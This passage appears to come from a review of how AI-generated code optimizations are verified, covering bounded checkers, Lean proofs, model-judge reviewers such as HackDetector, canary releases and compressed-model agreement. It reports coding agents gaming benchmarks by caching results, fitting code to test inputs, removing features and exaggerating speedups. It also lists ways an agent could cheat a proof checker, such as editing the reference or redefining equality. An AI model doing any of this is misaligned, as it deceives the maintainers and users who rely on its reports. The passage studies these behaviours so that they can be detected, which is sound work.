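Alive2 therefore accepted 38.2% of the 149 programs. Ye and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that such checkers can prove too little, but 61 of the other 92 programs were wrong by the rules of refinement, so the tool fell short only on the 31 (21%) for which it gave no verdict. Of the 125 programs that passed the tests, Alive2 showed that 37 (30%) were faulty. One of these always read from an array that the original read only under a certain condition, then did additions that the original skipped and whose results could be undefined. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and may make fewer such mistakes.

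When Taneja and colleagues used Alive2 to verify the 57 programs, they assumed that no two arrays overlap in memory and that the number of loop repetitions is a multiple of eight. If arrays do overlap, the fast version can give different results from the original. Consider a loop that sets a[i] = b[i] + 1, where b begins one entry before a. Then b[i] is the same memory as a[i−1], so each step uses the result of the previous one. If every entry starts at 0, the original writes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The fast version reads eight old values before it writes anything, so it writes 1, 1, 1. The proof doesn't cover a caller whose loop runs ten times, so someone would have to confirm that every caller meets both conditions.

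Other bounded checkers have similar gaps. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) describes a test of ESBMC, which looks for memory errors and arithmetic overflow in C and C++, on 8,918 programs written by language models and people. ESBMC could not parse 5,039 of them. A report of success meant only that ESBMC had found no violation within ten repetitions of each loop, and a timeout gave no information.

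A counterexample from a bounded checker is more useful than a clean result. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an agent translated programs into C and ran CBMC, another bounded checker, on them. CBMC caught 65 of 103 faulty programs and raised seven false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from mistakes in the preconditions, which define the inputs a program must handle.

Some systems supplement formal checking with a language model. T-LLM, by Fazel, Gamage and colleagues (2026), combines CBMC with a model that judges whether the code is correct. Ye and colleagues report that its false-acceptance rate was 33.8%. Acceptance by such a system is not a proof, because either part can let a faulty candidate through: CBMC checks only up to its bound, and the judge can be mistaken.

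A strict checker also can't make a model good at optimizing. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose output had to pass the checker Alive2. The model produced correct optimizations more consistently than one without the extra training, but it did not outperform Wyvern, a conventional optimizer.

### Agents that write proofs

The alternative to a solver is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or agent that wrote it. Liao and colleagues note that the proof often takes ten times as much code as the program. People therefore rarely used proof assistants for ordinary software, but agents can now do much of the work.

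Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write Lean proofs about LLVM optimizations. Trivet first divides a proof into cases and settles the routine ones without a model. The model then tries to prove the remaining cases while also looking for a counterexample, and Trivet uses whichever result Lean accepts first.

One of their examples shows how a proof can cover any number of loop repetitions. The old code sets x to n/a, rounded down, then repeatedly subtracts b from x and counts the subtractions. The new code divides n by a·b once. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old code starts with x = 33 and can subtract 4 eight times. The new code computes 100/12, which also rounds down to 8.

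The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Let q be the number of subtractions so far and x the amount left. The invariant is

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example, the left side starts as 0 + 8 and becomes 1 + 7 after one subtraction. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so the sum never changes. When the loop ends, x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q equals the new code's result. With 64-bit numbers the loop can run more than 10¹⁹ times, far too many for Alive2 to unroll.

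Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid optimizations. It proved all the valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the invalid ones, leaving one undecided. Many of the proofs covered every bit width at once, whereas Alive2 has to check 8-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit versions separately.

Of 30 valid optimizations with fixed widths and no loops, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. Half of the 30 were chosen because they had been hard for Alive2, so 20 out of 30 understates how well it does on typical code. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took a median of nearly eight minutes. But Alive2 ran out of time on the 32-bit version of a simple fact, that (x/y)·y ≤ x when division rounds down, which Trivet proved in under six minutes. Alive2 breaks the numbers into bits, which hides the algebra that makes this fact obvious. Trivet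 doesn't yet handle memory operations or floating-point numbers, and it supports only one simple kind of loop.

### Verified optimization in Lean

Ye and colleagues extended this approach from compiler rewrites to functions in ordinary programs. The agent has to find both a faster function f′ and a proof π:

minimize t_B(f′), subject to π: f = f′

Here t_B is the running time on a fixed workload B. A change that is easy to prove equivalent may save little time, so the agent has to decide whether to improve a candidate further, work on its proof or try a different candidate. If a proof attempt fails, the agent still doesn't know whether the code is wrong or the argument is incomplete.

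An agent could also try to cheat, for example by editing the reference or by redefining what "equal" means. Ye and colleagues therefore move each submission into a fresh copy of the project and accept it only if it meets four conditions:

1. The project builds, and every existing definition, including the reference, is identical to the original byte for byte. The agent can only add code.
2. The proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. In particular, it can't use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, which would let an agent assume the result.
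3. The function that runs is the one in the proof. Lean has features that attach separate compiled code to a definition, and an agent could use them to prove one function and run another.
4. The kernel checks every step. Lean can also settle a step by running compiled code, but then the proof would depend on the much larger compiler.

The checker also rejects any new rule that would change the meaning of equality for the data involved.

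One of the agent's rewrites computes the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of entries in a list that rise from left to right. For [2,5,3,4], the subsequence is 2, 3, 4, so the answer is 3. The reference tries both taking and skipping each entry, which leads to 2ⁿ branches on an increasing list of n entries.

The agent's version works backward from the end of the list and stores, for each entry, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. The final 4 gets 1, the 3 gets 2 because 4 can follow it, the 5 gets 1, and the 2 at the start gets 3. This takes about n² steps for a list of n entries. On the 261 test inputs, the total time fell from 1.424 seconds to 0.32 milliseconds, which is more than 4,000 times faster.

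The proof was hard because the reference remembers the last entry it took, while the table has no such memory. Let H(L, p) be the reference's answer for a list L when the last entry taken was p. Let Q(L, p) be the largest number in the table for L among entries greater than p. The agent proved this lemma:

Q(L, p) = H(L, p) for every list L and every p, including the case where no entry has been taken

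The proof is by induction on the length of the list. Both sides are 0 for an empty list. Otherwise, let x be the first entry and L′ the rest. If x is greater than p, the reference returns the larger of 1 + H(L′, x), for taking x, and H(L′, p), for skipping it. The table gets an entry for x with the value 1 + Q(L′, x), so Q(L, p) is the larger of 1 + Q(L′, x) and Q(L′, p). The lemma holds by induction for the shorter list L′, so the two results are equal. If x is not greater than p, both versions skip it.

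The final theorem needs only the case where no entry has been taken yet. But induction on that case alone would have failed, because after taking x, the agent would have had to prove a claim about L′ with x as the last entry taken. Proving the more general lemma made each step work, and the whole proof took only about 30 lines.

The same requirement would have stopped the faulty `select()`, because the agent could not have proved that checking three entries is enough. Agents could still use a shortcut for some inputs and fall back on the reference for the rest. Testing whether an input qualifies for the shortcut takes time on every call, but the agent can omit the test if the callers guarantee that every input qualifies. How much speed agents could gain this way is still unknown, because the study withheld the timing inputs and asked for functions that were correct on every input.

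### What agents achieved with a proof requirement

Ye and colleagues gave 189 short Lean functions from the Verina benchmark to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For 156 of them (83%), it produced a faster version that was proved equivalent to the original. The geometric mean speedup over all 189 was 1.85 times, but the median was only 1.12. Thirty-eight functions became more than twice as fast. The largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from calculating sums with a formula instead of a loop.

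The smaller gains are harder to interpret because running times fluctuate. In PIE, an earlier benchmark, timing identical programs against each other gave an average apparent speedup of 1.12. Ye and colleagues reduced this noise by timing each pair nine times and alternating which version ran first, and whatever noise remains doesn't affect the proofs.

The second experiment used 17 programs that the porting system AQUEDUCT had translated into Lean. The agent chose which functions to optimize and completed 92 proved rewrites, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.86. One of the functions removes duplicate titles from a list, keeping the last copy of each. The port searched its entire result for every new title, while the rewrite went through the list once, from the end, and kept a record of the titles it had seen. Reversing the order could easily make the function keep the wrong copy, and the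 proof rules out that error.

Whole programs gained much less. Ye and colleagues timed 51 typical uses, three per program. The optimized version was faster in 47, but the geometric mean speedup was only 1.12. Each program spent most of its running time in code that the agent hadn't rewritten. If the rewritten functions account for 23% of a program's running time, making them 1.86 times as fast makes the whole program 1.12 times as fast.

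The optimized Lean versions ran at 0.148 times the speed of the original C, C++, Go and Rust programs, so they took nearly seven times as long. Only three of the 51 uses were faster than in the original, because the translation to Lean lost far more speed than the optimizations recovered. The proofs also start from the Lean port, and only tests check that the port behaves like the original program.

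These results show that agents can prove that substantial changes to realistic code are correct, but they don't yet show that proof is a practical way to speed up existing software.

### What a proof has to trust

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, so the model has to match what the computer does. With Lean, the compiler and runtime system have to be trusted to preserve the meaning of the proved function. Alive2 relies on its solver and its formulas for LLVM's instructions being correct. It also doesn't check the later stages that turn LLVM's code into machine instructions.

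Getting the model right can be difficult even for experts. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's written description was unclear about what happens when an undefined value reaches `select`, an instruction that chooses between two values. The description had at least five possible interpretations, and different parts of the compiler used several of them. Two parts could each be correct under their own interpretation and still produce wrong code together. The researchers had to help LLVM's developers agree on a single meaning, and their work led to eight changes to the description.

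An equality proof also doesn't cover time or memory. In Lean's logic, the exponential search and the table are the same function. The proof stays valid even if the optimized function uses ten times as much memory, or runs faster on the timing workload and slower on everything else. Running time can also affect security. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the same answers as one that always reads the whole password, but an attacker can time it to learn how many characters were right. Ye and colleagues suggest proving limits on running time alongside equality, using an explicit model of the time each operation takes. They note that such a proof wouldn't replace measurement, because an algorithm with a better theoretical bound can still be slower in practice.

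Ye and colleagues excluded input and output from their study. To cover them, they propose describing a program as a function that receives responses from the outside world and returns the requests it would make next. Two versions are then equal if they make the same requests whenever they get the same responses. This would be too strict for many optimizations. For example, a program that saves 100 lines in one write makes different requests from one that uses 100 writes, even if the final file is identical.

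Ye and colleagues suggest proving a looser relation than equality here and for rounding differences in floating-point arithmetic. But someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, which brings back part of the problem of writing a specification. If the relation is too loose, an agent can again drop behavior that users need, so they want the relation to follow from what callers can observe.

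They also propose ways around Lean's slow execution. An agent could write low-level code and prove in Lean that it computes the reference function. For Rust, a tool called Aeneas translates part of the language into Lean functions. An agent could optimize the Rust code directly, translate the original and optimized versions, and prove the translations equal. The program would then run as ordinary compiled Rust, but its users would have to trust that Aeneas's translations are correct.

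## The case for reviewing the change and releasing it in stages

A test suite or a proof covers only the properties someone chose to check. Advocates of review therefore want someone to read every optimization before it replaces the reference. They also want a small share of users to receive it first.

Reading the change helps because a faulty optimization can look wrong in the code even when its results look right. The agent's version of `select()` compared only three row numbers. A reviewer who knows that a slice needs consecutive rows can see the problem without finding a list that triggers it. If a patch deletes a feature, as one model's patch to the Python library Pydantic did, the diff shows the removed lines even if no test uses the feature. Code that recognizes a benchmark's exact input and returns a stored answer is also hard to mistake for a real optimization.

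A reviewer may also have good reasons to refuse a correct change. If the new version runs 2% faster but adds 400 lines that nobody on the team understands, the harm from later mistakes could outweigh the benefit of the speedup.

Real users send inputs that nobody thought to test, and these can expose faults that reviewers missed. Releasing the change to a small group first limits the damage. Suppose a function runs ten million times a day and the optimized version is wrong on one input in a thousand. It would return 10,000 wrong results a day if it handled all the traffic, but only 100 if it handled 1%, and the team could restore the old version once someone noticed.

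### HackDetector

Agents write changes faster than people can read them, so models now do some of the reading. Most projects handle changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits that maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject. At OpenAI, the company's coding agent, Codex, reviews every pull request, according to ZenML's *Scaling Performance Engineering for ChatGPT at Hyperscale*. The monitoring company Datadog uses Codex to review how a change affects connected systems, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026).

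Shetty and Jain built a reviewer of this kind, HackDetector, for the GSO benchmark. For each patch, it assembles a case file for the judge with the relevant tests, the model's patch, the human expert's patch for comparison, and a short rubric that defines what counts as an improvement and what counts as gaming the benchmark.

GPT-5 then reads the file K separate times. Each time it decides whether the patch is a reward hack and gives its reasons. The majority verdict becomes the label, with

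confidence = max(hack verdicts, legitimate verdicts) / K

If seven of nine readings find a hack, the label is "hack" and the confidence is 78%.

Voting reduces random mistakes. If each reading were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But the same model reads the same file each time, so it may misunderstand the code in the same way on every reading and produce a wrong label with a confidence of 100%.

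On average, HackDetector flagged about 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests caught only about two-fifths of the hacks. The hacks included caching results from earlier calls, fitting the code to the test inputs and removing features. Shetty and Jain found that hack rates fall as GSO's speed threshold tightens. But a speed threshold can't replace reviewing the change, because skipping necessary work also makes code faster.

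These rates depend on the judge being right. Shetty and Jain tuned the system and its rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. Those checks should reduce false alarms, since a person would notice a legitimate patch that was wrongly flagged. They reveal much less about hacks that HackDetector missed, since the checks covered only detected hacks.

### How reliable model judges are

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with hidden tests. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, but withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The judge read the problem and the finished solution, then classified the solution as a reward hack, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic, meaning code that handles only some cases. One heuristic solution worked out the answer for inputs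 up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, because most of the large tests probably expected 0.

The hidden tests produced both false positives and false negatives. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Anthropic's agent Claude Code produced six solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test, and two of those six were legitimate attempts. Three other solutions used a heuristic and passed all the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed.

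Gabor and colleagues found the judge highly effective on unambiguous problems, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. However, they manually reviewed only 27 cases that had raised suspicion, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were legitimate. As with HackDetector, their results are better evidence about false alarms than about missed hacks.

A stored answer is easy to recognize, but deciding whether two complicated programs compute the same thing can take much more work. Hu and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, asked models to speed up GPU kernels that draw a 3D scene by blending many translucent blobs, called splats. One of these kernels came from a project named Seele, whose developers had already optimized it. It processes splats in groups of 32:

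1. Each of 32 threads checks whether one splat in the group is opaque enough to matter.
2. The threads combine their answers into a shared list.
3. Every thread goes through the whole list and blends each splat on it into its own pixel.

GPT-5 sped up the second step with a hardware instruction that collects one bit from each thread. But it treated the loop in the third step as redundant and removed it. Each thread then blended at most one splat from each group, and the images became much worse. After Hu and Zhou restored the loop by hand, the kernel ran 6% faster than the original.

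Hu and Zhou had a second model compare the rewritten code with the original to catch such errors. GPT-5 was the best of their models at this, even though it had written the version without the loop. A model that is good at finding this kind of mistake can evidently still make it, which is a reason to have code checked separately after it is written. A checker could also find a difference it couldn't repair, so Hu and Zhou corrected the Seele code and another kernel themselves. Their experiments covered only three rendering systems and models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current checker would miss a fault.

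### What happens to performance changes in open-source projects

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. All came from open-source projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, between December 2024 and June 2026. The sample has equal numbers of agent and human requests for every week.

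| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge, if merged | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Mainly relied on a benchmark, if validated | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Mainly relied on reasoning about the code, if validated | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Gave any performance figure, if validated | 50.9% | 52.4% |

"Reasoning about the code" means arguing, for example, that the new algorithm takes fewer steps. Such an argument can be correct and still be a poor guide to running time. By the end of the period, agents and people used benchmarks about equally often. Three language models classified the evidence by majority vote, so some labels are probably wrong. In a pilot study with two models, a hand check found that about 10% of the labels for type of evidence were wrong.

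A speed benchmark can show that the optimized version takes half as long without showing that it returns the same results, so a reviewer needs separate evidence that its behavior is unchanged.

The gap in merge rates between agents and people seems to be larger for optimizations than for other work. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people across all kinds of closed pull requests. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) reports that projects rejected 36.5% of agents' pull requests about performance and 22.7% of their other requests. This may be because maintainers, the people who run a project, examine optimizations more strictly.

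In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had proposed by October 2025. The best predictor of whether a project merged a fix was how often it had merged agents' earlier pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The researchers did not detect a higher acceptance rate for fixes that came with tests or measurements. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of rejections, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 3%.

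Many merged fixes may have had no review at all. With some agents, the person who runs the agent also opens the pull request and can often merge it. The researchers counted 306 fixes that such operators merged themselves, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% have no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix that was supposed to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks the store but never puts anything in it, so the program still recomputes the data each time. Someone who read those 19 lines closely could have noticed the error.

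Qi and colleagues then built and ran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen gave the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. They also generated tests for every changed line and ran them on the old and new versions to compare behavior. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior on inputs that the projects' tests didn't cover.

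That number is high, but it isn't an estimate for all merged fixes, because the researchers chose fixes they could easily build and measure. Some of the differences may also be harmless or intended. Still, all 14 changes reached the main version of a project.

The rejected fixes were often bad, whatever the maintainers' reasons for rejecting them. The researchers reran 23 that had reported a measurement, and only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement. One intended optimization to the scheduling program Cal.com was 25% slower and returned only half the available time slots for one time zone.

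These results count against the review that projects often do, but not against careful reading. In another experiment, a Claude Opus judge received 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, each pair by the same agent in the same project. Without knowing the outcomes, it preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often objecting to unnecessary code and exaggerated claims in the rejected one. This shows that the patches contain signs a reader can use, although a judge that agrees with a maintainer may still be wrong about the code.

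Sometimes a reviewer can find out that an optimization gains little just by asking. Microsoft's agent Copilot proposed storing some frequently used data in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, and a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and its request to make the change was closed four hours after it opened.

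### OpenAI's Performance Factory

Companies that rely heavily on agents have to decide what their engineers should focus on. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes how an OpenAI team built the advertising product for ChatGPT with no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, kept agents in sandboxes and reviewed pull requests in batches.

In November 2026, OpenAI described the Performance Factory, a system in which Codex agents find and fix slowdowns in ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns*, explains how a case moves through it:

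1. An alert reports a problem, such as slower responses.
2. An agent opens a task and investigates. It follows written instructions based on the methods of OpenAI's performance engineers, who had built more than 30 tools for this work.
3. The agent records its findings and proposes a fix.
4. An engineer reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.
5. After deployment, another agent checks whether performance has returned to its earlier level.

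The process also includes an adversarial review, an attempt to prove the diagnosis wrong before anyone acts on it. A mistaken diagnosis can lead to a fix that is harmless but useless, or to one that removes something the program needs.

In just over three months, the system handled more than 1,700 investigations and identified a cause in over 600. About 400 of those led to a proposed fix. OpenAI deployed around 50 fixes that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion, and about 15 of these were pull requests that Codex wrote and engineers left unchanged. OpenAI also manually reviewed 100 suggested causes and graded 70% as accurate.

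So engineers shipped roughly 4% of the proposed fixes as written. Some of the rest may have been waiting for review, but Faisal also quotes OpenAI as saying that "getting fixes right has been harder than finding the cause". Some proposals were too complicated and others introduced new problems, and a team that merged every proposal automatically would have released those too.

The last step checks speed. If a fix made ChatGPT fast again by skipping part of its work, response times would return to normal and the agent could report success. The tests and the engineer who reads the pull request would have to catch the fault.

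### Shadow runs, canary releases and rollback

A shadow run tests the candidate on live traffic before any user depends on it. The service answers each request with the reference and sends a copy of the request to the candidate. It compares the two results, then discards the candidate's. The Ladybird developers did something similar when they browsed the web with both versions of their JavaScript engine running.

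A shadow run is differential testing with real inputs, so nobody has to guess what users will send. But it can double the computing needed, and the optimized version must not charge a credit card or send an email a second time. If the optimized version writes to its own copy of a database, that copy can start to differ from the original, and later comparisons may then fail for reasons unrelated to the optimization. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to a change, because users don't see the optimized version's results.

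In a canary release, a small share of users receives the candidate's results. A team might start with 1% of traffic, compare errors and response times with those of the remaining users, and then move to 5%, 25% and finally everyone. If something goes wrong, the team puts the reference back into service, which is called a rollback.

A small canary group can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the candidate fails on one request in a million and the service handles ten million a day. A shadow run on all the traffic would hit about ten failures a day. A canary with 1% of the traffic would handle only 100,000 requests a day, so it would have a 9.5% chance of hitting at least one failure per day.

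Existing errors also make new ones harder to detect. If 0.1% of requests already fail for other reasons, the canary group has about 100 failures a day, and that number typically varies by about 10 by chance. A candidate that causes 10% more failures adds only 10 a day. The excess would take about nine days to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

Monitoring can miss faults that don't raise errors. The faulty `select()` silently returns the wrong rows, so a canary that counts crashes and measures response times would show an improvement. A shadow run that compares the rows could catch the fault, but only if someone requests an affected list during the run. Degraded language models have reached users in a similar way, because monitoring systems don't distinguish a slightly worse answer from any other.

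Slow failures can appear after the canary period ends. Suppose a candidate leaks 50 megabytes of memory an hour on a server with 16 gigabytes to spare. The server runs out of memory after about 13 days. If the team deploys a new version every day, each deployment restarts the program and clears its memory, so the fault may not appear until deployments stop for a holiday.

Teams therefore keep monitoring after everyone has the new version. Atlassian's *catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in jira cloud* describes a system that checks each combination of customer and request type separately. For each one, it calculates the time within which 90% of the day's requests finish and compares this with the same customer's history. A slowdown for one customer can trigger an alert even if it might not show up in an average over all customers.

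This method can miss slowdowns too. If only the slowest 5% of requests get slower, the time within which 90% finish doesn't change. A very gradual decline can also go unnoticed if the comparison period moves forward each day, because the recent slow days become part of the baseline. Atlassian reports that finding the cause after an alert can take days and that many investigations end without an answer.

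A team can roll back a change without fully diagnosing the problem, but it has to know which change to undo. That is easy during a canary release of a single optimization, but much harder weeks later, after hundreds of other changes, some of which may depend on the faulty one. Restoring the old code also doesn't repair data that the candidate has already written. The reference may be unable to read files that the candidate saved in a new format, so a team that wants a usable rollback has to test this before the release begins.

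## The case for statistical agreement when models are compressed or replaced

A compressed language model would fail almost any check designed for ordinary code. It phrases many answers differently from the original, so a side-by-side comparison would show many differences. The two models aren't equivalent, so no one can prove that they are. A reviewer also can't read billions of weights and judge whether a change to them is harmless.

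Advocates of statistical agreement conclude that these checks set the wrong standard. Users need correct and useful answers but rarely a particular wording, and even the original doesn't reliably give them identical results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had an unmodified model attempt 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice. The two attempts had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. The unmodified model would therefore fail a check that required closer agreement.

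Requiring identical output would also be expensive. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, reduced the model Llama-3.3-70B from 16 bits per number to an average of 3.59. It then ran on two GPUs instead of four, and each GPU produced 3.1 to 3.7 times as much text per second. The compressed model kept 99.1% of the original's average benchmark score. Advocates would accept such a model if its performance on tasks that resemble its real work drops by less than a margin set in advance.

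### Why the same weights give different answers

A model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then draws one at random based on those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

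Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

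Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because batch sizes vary, not because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. GPU kernels split long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding determines which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

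The lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this method.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can change answers too, especially for models that reason at length before answering. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command on about 25,000 benchmark questions. On 1.3% of the questions, the result flipped, meaning it changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the model to another type of GPU flipped 2.7%. Neither the repeat run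 nor the move significantly lowered accuracy.

Kernels that add numbers in a fixed order let a team check that new server code leaves every answer unchanged, as long as the new code keeps that order. They can't make a compressed model's answers match the original's, because compression changes the weights.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values. A simple method spaces them evenly between the smallest weight L and the largest weight U in a group, then rounds each weight w to the nearest one:

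Δ = (U − L) / (2ᵇ − 1)

ŵ = L + Δ · round((w − L) / Δ)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 1.2. Four bits allow 16 values, so the step Δ between them is 2/15, or about 0.133, and a weight of 0.5 rounds to 0.533. The variance of the rounding error is about Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance. But storing 70 billion weights at 4 bits instead of 16 reduces their size from 140 gigabytes to 35, plus a little space for each group's range.

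Two 4-bit models can differ considerably in quality. Some formats center the range on zero, so a group of values whose largest magnitude is 1.2 needs a range from −1.2 to 1.2, even if the values don't fill it. Helcig and colleagues show that this makes the rounding step 1.2 times as large as it would be with a range fitted to the values, and the error variance 1.44 times as large. They also found that some layers tolerate rounding much better than others, so their method gives each layer between 2 and 8 bits.

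Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero:

ŵ = m · w, where m is 0 or 1

Magnitude pruning sets m to 0 for the weights closest to zero. This can remove the wrong weights, because a weight's effect also depends on its input. A weight of 0.01 with an input of 500 adds 5 to the result, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 2 adds only 1. Other methods therefore account for typical inputs, and some remove whole layers. Scattered zeros save time only if the hardware can skip them, so some developers remove two weights in every group of four, a pattern that certain GPUs can process faster.

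Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a teacher's wrong answers contain useful information. An image classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. To make these differences easier to learn, they raised the temperature T in the formula that turns the teacher's scores zᵢ into probabilities:

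pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.90%, 0.09% and 0.005%, so the student learns little except the right answer. At T = 5 they are 72%, 18% and 10%. The student trains at the same temperature to minimize −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ are the student's, and returns to T = 1 for normal use.

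In a test on handwritten digits, the student made 74 errors, compared with 67 for the teacher and 146 for a network of the student's size trained without a teacher. The student can also learn about cases missing from its training data. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the training images, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering 3. But they note that a small model typically can't match its teacher's probabilities exactly.

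Commercial services often return only text, so a developer may not see the teacher's probabilities. The developer can instead collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and train the student to predict them token by token. Each answer contains only the tokens that the teacher sampled, so the student needs many examples to learn how likely the alternatives were.

### Cheaper pipelines

A team can also cut costs without changing any model, by changing how a pipeline uses them:

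| Change | How it saves money | How it can change answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | Each call costs less | It may fail on harder documents |
| Routing | Only difficult requests go to the expensive model | The router may mistake a hard request for an easy one |
| Shorter prompt | The model reads fewer tokens | A deleted instruction may have covered a rare case |
| Cached answers | A repeated question needs no new model call | The stored answer may be out of date |
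| Truncated context | The model reads only part of a conversation or document | The missing part may contain a fact it needs |

If a cheap model costs a tenth as much as an expensive one and handles 80% of requests, routing cuts the bill by 72%, ignoring the cost of the router. Suppose the router sends 2% of all requests to the cheap model by mistake, and the cheap model fails on half of those. If the expensive model would have answered them correctly, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but all the new failures are on hard requests.

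Semantic caching, which reuses an answer when a new question is similar to an old one, also risks giving the wrong answer. For example, questions about returning a product after 13 days and after 31 days look alike but may need different answers.

Kaplan suggests using the same statistical methods not only for compressed models but also for shorter prompts, compacted conversations and truncated search results, because the methods require only the outputs. Kaplan's experiments covered only ways of running a single model faster.

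Speculative decoding preserves the original model's output probabilities. A small model drafts several tokens, and the original, larger model checks them in one pass. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gave it p, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). Apart from rounding, each token then has the same probability as it would with the large model alone. Looser acceptance rules are faster but don't guarantee this.

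### Measures of agreement

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes measures of capability, which show how well each model performs, from measures of distance, which show how far apart two models are. The simplest capability measure is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Another is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln q(xₜ))

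Here q(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity can be computed without an answer key, but better predictions of some tokens can hide worse predictions of others. Kaplan also found that broken, repetitive output can have a lower (better) perplexity than the text it replaced.

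Distance measures compare the two models' next-token probabilities, p for the original and q for the compressed model, after the same preceding text:

- **KL divergence** is Σ p·ln(p/q).
- **Total variation** is ½·Σ|p − q|, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others.
- **Top-token agreement** is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token.

These can rank the same changes differently, as two constructed examples with three possible tokens show:

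| Original | Compressed | KL divergence | Total variation | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 46%, 49%, 5% | 0.003 | 0.04 | no |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.051 | 0.10 | yes |

The second change is larger by both KL divergence and total variation, but only the first changes the output at temperature 0.

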